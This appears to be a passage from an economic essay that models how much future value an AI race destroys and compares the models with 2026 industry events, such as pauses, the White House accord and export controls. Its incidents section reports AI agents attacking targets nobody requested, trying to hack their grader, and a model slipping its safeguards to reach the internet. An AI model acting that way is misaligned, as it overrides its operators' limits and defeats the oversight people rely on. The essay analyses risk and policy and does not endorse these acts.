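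In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of what can be removed. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with other parameter values, the best share averages 8.1 percent, but it is zero in a third of them, mostly because the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it.

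None of these figures includes future generations, so even people who care only about those now alive have reason to spend heavily on safety. Adding one future generation as large as today's population raises the baseline from 15.8 to 29.5 percent and the simulated average from 8.1 to 18.4 percent.

### When standing still is dangerous

Gan reports that Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner show that faster technological development can lower total risk when stagnation is dangerous. As Jones describes their work, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend sufficiently on safety. It may then be best to get through that period quickly.

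Suppose a society takes a century to pass through a range of technology levels, and each year in that range carries a 0.5 percent risk of disaster. The total risk is 39 percent. Passing through twice as fast lowers it to 22 percent. A society that stops partway and stays there will eventually meet disaster.

The argument applies to state hazard, which comes from having a technology, but not to step hazard, which comes from each new advance. It also has little bearing on a race that moves effort from safety to capability, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity that grows faster or slower. In Gan's calibration, the safety knowledge gained by waiting outweighs the added state hazard.

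### What delay does to the loss

If only survival counts and delay costs nothing, the share of value lost is

$$L = 1 - \frac{1-P_{\text{race}}}{1-P_{\text{coordinated}}}.$$

With Gan's risks of 75 and 5.8 percent, $L$ is about 73 percent. With 25 and 3.8 percent, it is about 22 percent. Now suppose that each year of delay costs a fraction $\rho$ of what survivors will have. If coordination delays arrival by $D$ years,

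$$L = 1 - \frac{1-P_{\text{race}}}{1-P_{\text{coordinated}}}\,e^{\rho D}.$$

The rate $\rho$ can account for impatience, deaths while people wait, and dangers that AI would have removed. Coordination delays AI's arrival by 51 months in the main case and about 30 months in the lower one.

| Cost of delay per year | $L$, 75% racing risk | $L$, 25% racing risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 22% |
| 3% | 70% | 16% |
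| 10% | 59% | 0% |
| 20% | 38% | −29% |
| 30% | 5% | −65% |

Racing becomes better than the common rule when the loss from delay exceeds about 31 percent a year in the main case or 10 percent in the lower one. A negative $L$ doesn't mean that competition is better than coordination, because coordinated laboratories could also choose to finish sooner. They would choose the racing speed only if the loss from delay reached 8.3 percent a month in the main case or 1.7 percent in the lower one, because that is how much a month of delay reduces the hazard at that speed.

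Racing is easier to defend if slowing down reduces the risk only slightly. If 30 months of delay cut the risk only from 25 to 20 percent, racing would be better whenever each year of delay lost more than about 2.6 percent of future value.

### If only people now alive count

Around 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, they could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live another 1,400 years. Launching immediately then raises their life expectancy if the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is below $1 - 40/1400$, or 97 percent.

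More generally, let $m_0$ and $m_1$ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the quality of life. Launching increases quality-adjusted life expectancy when the risk is below

$$1 - \frac{q_0 m_1}{q_1 m_0}.$$

The 97 percent figure depends on giving every year of life equal value, however far in the future it comes. Discounting future years at 3 percent lowers the cutoff to about 44 percent, because most of the added centuries then have almost no value. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

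Like Jones's cutoffs, the 97 percent compares superintelligence now with none at all. If Bostrom's life expectancies are applied to Gan's two paths, and any catastrophe strikes at the end of the takeoff, people can expect about 339 more years of life in the 75 percent race and 1,148 under the common rule. The 339 years are far more than the 40 they would have without AI, but about 70 percent fewer than under the common rule. In the lower case, the race loses 17 percent. Both losses are close to those for the laboratories, because people with 40 years left die at 2.5 percent a year, which is near Gan's 3 percent discount rate.

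However, individuals can disagree. By the same calculation, the 75 percent race is better for someone with less than about three years to live, and the 25 percent race is better for someone with less than about ten. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

In Bostrom's model, waiting is also often best if safety improves over time. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a fifth each year, people with 40 years left do best to wait about three years, until the risk is near 10 percent. He often finds it best to reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment for months or a few years, during which researchers can study the actual system.

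In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly an argument for acceleration, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. In the forum version of the paper, Bostrom stresses that an overall judgment would have to include other factors, among them the view that minimizes existential risk. Others may count fewer people's interests than Bostrom does. One commenter on the paper observes that governments give relatively little weight even to people now living in other countries.

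### If future generations count

If future generations count fully, a few years of delay sacrifices almost no value. If humanity could have a million more years of equal value, a 51-month delay would lose 0.0004 percent of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by even a thousandth of a percentage point. Gan's coordinated laboratories accept a 5.8 percent risk partly because they discount the future, and a planner who didn't would wait longer to lower the risk further. Compared with a completely safe benchmark, racing would lose 75 percent of future value in the main case and 25 percent in the lower one.

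Someone who discounts at 3 percent a year gives a benefit a century away 5 percent of its full weight. But $L$ is still 70 percent in the main case, because coordination delays arrival by only about four years. The disagreement over future generations therefore barely changes the share that racing destroys, but it greatly changes how much people should sacrifice to prevent that loss.

People who care about their own survival may still take risks with AI, since it might extend their lives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors should accept more. Safety techniques might lead these actors to launch sooner, so spreading the techniques wouldn't always reduce the risk.

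### If the winner matters

All these calculations assume that a surviving future is equally good whoever builds the technology. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says people can easily imagine bad futures, such as the permanent, total victory of their ideological enemies. Someone who fears that outcome may accept a higher risk of extinction to prevent it.

Suppose a state values its own victory at 1 and a rival's at 0, and that racing would raise its chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent. In Gan's main case, the state expects $0.25 \times 0.7 = 0.18$ from racing and $0.942 \times 0.5 = 0.47$ from coordination, so it still prefers to coordinate. In the lower case, it expects 0.53 from racing and 0.48 from coordination, so it prefers to race. If its rival thinks the same way, both race, neither gains an advantage, and each expects only 0.38.

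If the state thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as its own would be good, and each side is equally likely to win, survival has an expected value of zero to the state. $L$ is then undefined, because it is a share of the value under coordination, which is zero. The two sides could raise that value above zero by agreeing to limit what the winner may do.

Coordination can also make the future worse. Bostrom warns that enforcing a pause could require a strong control apparatus and push the world toward totalitarianism. If that permanently reduced the value of the future by more than 22 percent, it would outweigh the gain from coordination in the lower case, even if the delay itself did no harm. In the main case, the reduction would have to exceed 73 percent.

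## How the models' assumptions compare with the AI industry in 2026

In these models, a race destroys a large share of value only if winning is much better than losing, rushing makes disaster more likely, rivals fail to hold back, and the danger is serious. Events in 2026 provide evidence on all four conditions, but much less on how serious the danger is than on the other three.

### Does the winner take all?

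In many of the models, the first to finish takes the whole prize, and in Gan's calibration one laboratory wins half of everything at stake. The main argument against assuming such a large prize is that AI knowledge spreads quickly. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, and said little about how it worked. The release alone showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

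Companies also copy each other by *distillation*, or training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too.

The lead also changes hands often. Arbel and Tokson write that laboratories change places on the leaderboards every month, and that customers care about cost and reliability as well as intelligence. The Internet Governance Project (2026) adds that businesses adopted GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, because it was cheap. But the blogger Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that two American companies dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Both views can be right if the lead mostly changes hands within a very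 small group. A close race within that group would still be intense, because firms in the patent-race models compete hardest when they are nearly level.

In Gan's model, a four-month lead over a single rival gives the leader odds of winning of only about 1.35 to 1. If the prize were worth as much as a surviving laboratory's ordinary business, instead of three times as much, the incentive to race would halve and the loss of future value would fall from 70 to 40 percent.

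Besides a market, states may be racing for what Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a superintelligence might provide one by neutralising an enemy's nuclear deterrent. The superintelligence could locate the enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defence that nothing gets through. The paper also reports that the political scientist James Fearon argues countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence, and that other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

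Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, distinguishes whether such a system is possible from whether the United States could build one soon enough to matter, and he doubts that it could. He points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and still failed to get the governments it wanted. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, who have used stone-age weapons to drive off outsiders. The wars are better evidence than the island, which nobody has much to gain from conquering, but the American advantage in them was probably far smaller than the one a superintelligence might give.

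The best argument for a lasting lead is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better successors, which do the same in turn. Arbel and Tokson, writing in May 2026, reply that returns to AI research diminish and that chips, industrial capacity and electricity would become the bottleneck, so a rival would soon catch up once it reached the same stage. In September, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its own successors. This acceleration makes past leads, which leaked to rivals, a less reliable guide to the next few years, but it doesn't refute Arbel and Tokson, since progress can speed up at several companies without widening the gaps between them.

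Rivals race according to the prize they expect, and they can be wrong about it. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If laboratories in Gan's model believed in a prize that didn't exist, they would race just as fast and lose the same 70 percent, because the size of the prize affects $L$ only through the speeds they choose. The evidence on leaky knowledge therefore lowers the estimated loss for companies that accept it, but changes the estimate very little for governments that share Trump's view.

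### Critics who reject the race picture

Arbel and Tokson go further and deny that there is a race. They argue that the space race ended with the Moon landing, but military AI has no such endpoint. A country could win permanently only by conquering its rival, or by crippling or threatening it so badly that it could never compete again. They also suspect that talk of a race helps to create one, since each country's investment looks like a threat to the other. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. In early 2025, Mateusz similarly found that Chinese leaders were mostly interested in particular applications of AI.

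Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has no finish line. Nobody ever wins, and firms earn more or less as they advance. Racing loses at most 17 percent in the main example, so the criticism that AI races have no finish line points to smaller losses among companies. It doesn't remove the danger. Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a prize for the winner, but they still describe building superintelligence before anyone can make it reliably safe as "a race toward a brick wall".

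The Internet Governance Project describes AI as part of a global digital market, in which American and Chinese firms depend on each other and customers buy from both, rather than as a race or a threat to human control. If that description is complete, competition destroys little future value, because rushing does not make a shared disaster more likely. But the Project's evidence covers prices, trade and adoption, and does not show whether people could control a much more capable system.

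Its more telling point is about consistency. Slowing down worldwide would require China's cooperation, yet Anthropic also wants to deny China advanced chips.

### Incidents, pauses and the cost of speed

In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The blogger thezvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that for months OpenAI had been training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that it noticed this only after the attack. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that an internal OpenAI model later got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Amodei says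 that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

These incidents are evidence of poor controls, but much weaker evidence that competition made the controls poor, because a company can overlook a message board even when it isn't rushing. The case for blaming the race would be stronger if staff had planned to check and ran out of time, or if companies under less pressure had fewer incidents. Arbel and Tokson say that a race either puts real pressure on laboratories or gives them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety.

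The distinction matters for $L$, the share of future value that racing destroys. If coordinated laboratories would have been just as careless, the incidents are a reason to expect more danger with or without a race, and $L$ barely changes. Danger counts as a loss from racing only if more time or attention would have removed it.

The pauses are better evidence about incentives. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models to work on safety, and said the pause hurt its competitive position. On 30 November Anthropic postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of Anthropic's engineers have moved from improving capabilities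 to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story, Amodei also confirmed that the company had recently pushed back its release schedule.

Safety and capability work therefore compete for the same people and the same months at both companies, as nearly every race model assumes. It is less clear whether the extra months make AI safer. Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, but nobody outside the company can tell how many it would have fixed without the extra time.

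Amodei argues that extra time is worth more now than it was in 2023. Slowing down made little sense to him then, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. In his view, studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the value of a month in Gan's model has risen, which would make the loss larger for a given racing risk because coordinated laboratories would gain more from going slowly. But Amodei is a chief executive with a stake in the answer, and nobody has measured how much the extra time is worth.

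### What the companies have promised

Huamani and Chan (2026) observe in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but they list competition, profit and Trump's opposition as obstacles. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as its models reach set levels of capability and risk. In February 2026 Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever those safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is much like the behavior of the leader in the 2013 model, which can take precautions only in proportion to its lead.

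In July, 1,324 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to prepare for a slowdown, but the letter did not commit anyone to one.

Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace.

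The replies varied. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented either OpenAI incident, because both involved systems in testing or internal use. It would also hide progress from rivals, which makes it easier to race in secret in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Trump rejected a slowdown, and Alberto writes that China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook".

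On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they don't hack into systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator does the same from outside.
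- A committee of independent board members receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord names no common auditor and no standard way of testing, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards. None of the accord's four layers limits speed, so in Gan's model the accord does not change the reasons to race.

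The next table lists what each step obliges anyone to do.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Resulting obligation |
|---|---|---|
| July | *Pacing the Frontier* letter | None |
| 12 September | Amodei's essay and Altman's reply | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators |
| 29 September | White House accord | Six companies promise controls and audits, with no legal duty |
| 30 November | Anthropic's delay | Anthropic alone waits at least six weeks to start training its next model |
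| 30 November | Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic alone waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | The six promise an internal team and an auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |

The deadlines came from a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, and some are firmer than others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee review by 31 January, which is weaker wording than the White House used for the minimum standards.

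Outside evaluators have begun work at Anthropic. In a later post, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that the laboratories aren't giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. This is a serious weakness if the evaluators are supposed to let rivals trust each other, because firms that can't verify a rival's slowdown have little reason to match it.

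The government imposed the year's strictest restriction on the AI industry in June, when the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities, so it cut off everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The order restricted who could use finished models but didn't limit how fast anyone could build new ones.

### How much this restraint is worth

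*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but asks Congress for speed limits. Ya Libnan reports that Amodei suggests companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days, though the comparison is rough because Amodei presents that period as a first, experimental step. Still, Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if every company had to observe it. This is much as the models predict, since a company loses less by holding back when its rivals do too.

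In Gan's model, a delay like Anthropic's six-week one reduces the chance of catastrophe only slightly. The chance falls from 75 percent to about 74 percent if one laboratory takes six weeks longer over the takeoff, and to about 72 percent if all three do. The actual reduction may be smaller, because Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay and expects to make up some of the time. A report summarized by Fudan University also concludes that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one. However, Anthropic says it will extend the delay if its security hasn't improved enough by January.

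Some critics doubt Anthropic's motives. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, raising \$81.3 billion, and Alberto notes that some people had already read the September essay as marketing for the share sale. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can afford to comply and small ones can't. The restraint would still have some value if the motives were selfish, since Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect even self-interested firms to want a common rule. If Sacks is right, the rule would reduce the number of competitors, which raises the danger in some of these models and lowers it in others.

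Tan's assumption that a rival accelerates by default now looks too pessimistic. Two leading companies accepted delays in the autumn of 2026, and at least one says the delay hurt it. But OpenAI paused after an incident and Anthropic made its own decision two months later, so neither case shows a firm slowing down because its rival had, the behavior that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Congress had passed no new law by the start of December. The restraint so far lowers the estimated loss only slightly.

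### How large is the risk?

Published estimates of the danger range from about 5 to 75 percent, partly because they are estimates of different things. With these estimates, racing in Gan's model destroys from less than 4 percent to 70 percent of future value.

The companies haven't narrowed the range. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and thezvi objects that he asserts this without arguing for it. Ya Libnan cites an Axios report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

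A safety record can't show how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that nobody survives, because anyone able to check the record would find no such catastrophe in it. Huamani and Chan quote Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, who would like people to judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether they have gone years without a crash. That works for airlines because they have a long record of flights that includes some crashes.

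The four years without an AI catastrophe between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and November 2026 also don't firmly rule out a risk close to the highest estimates. If the hazard had been constant at 6.2 percent a month, there would still have been a 5 percent chance of getting through those years without a catastrophe, and the chance of one in the next 18 months would be about 67 percent.

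The hazard probably isn't constant either. In Gan's main case, three quarters of it falls in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. The chance of getting through the first 15 months unharmed would be 71 percent if the total risk were 75 percent, and 93 percent if it were 25 percent. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely would still give the more dangerous one a probability of 43 percent after 15 safe months.

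Smaller incidents are common enough to count, but nobody knows how many break-ins like the one at Hugging Face correspond to one catastrophe. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that would be a survivable accident, and it would leave the chance of something worse uncertain. So the events of 2026 give no reason to raise or lower the estimated loss by changing the assumed size of the risk.

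Amodei also rejects the idea that AI carries one fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on what developers do. The models also make the risk depend on developers' choices, so calculating $L$ requires two estimates of it, one for the race and one for coordination. If racing carries a 50 percent risk and coordination 5 percent, racing destroys 47 percent of the value expected under coordination, ignoring any value lost to delay. If coordination carries a 40 percent risk instead, racing destroys 17 percent.

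Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman gave a reason to expect the higher number when they warned, also on 30 November, that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If so, laboratories that agreed only to slow down would still build a system nobody could control. To remove that part of the danger, the laboratories would also have to agree on a limit to how far they go, as Altman and Brockman propose.
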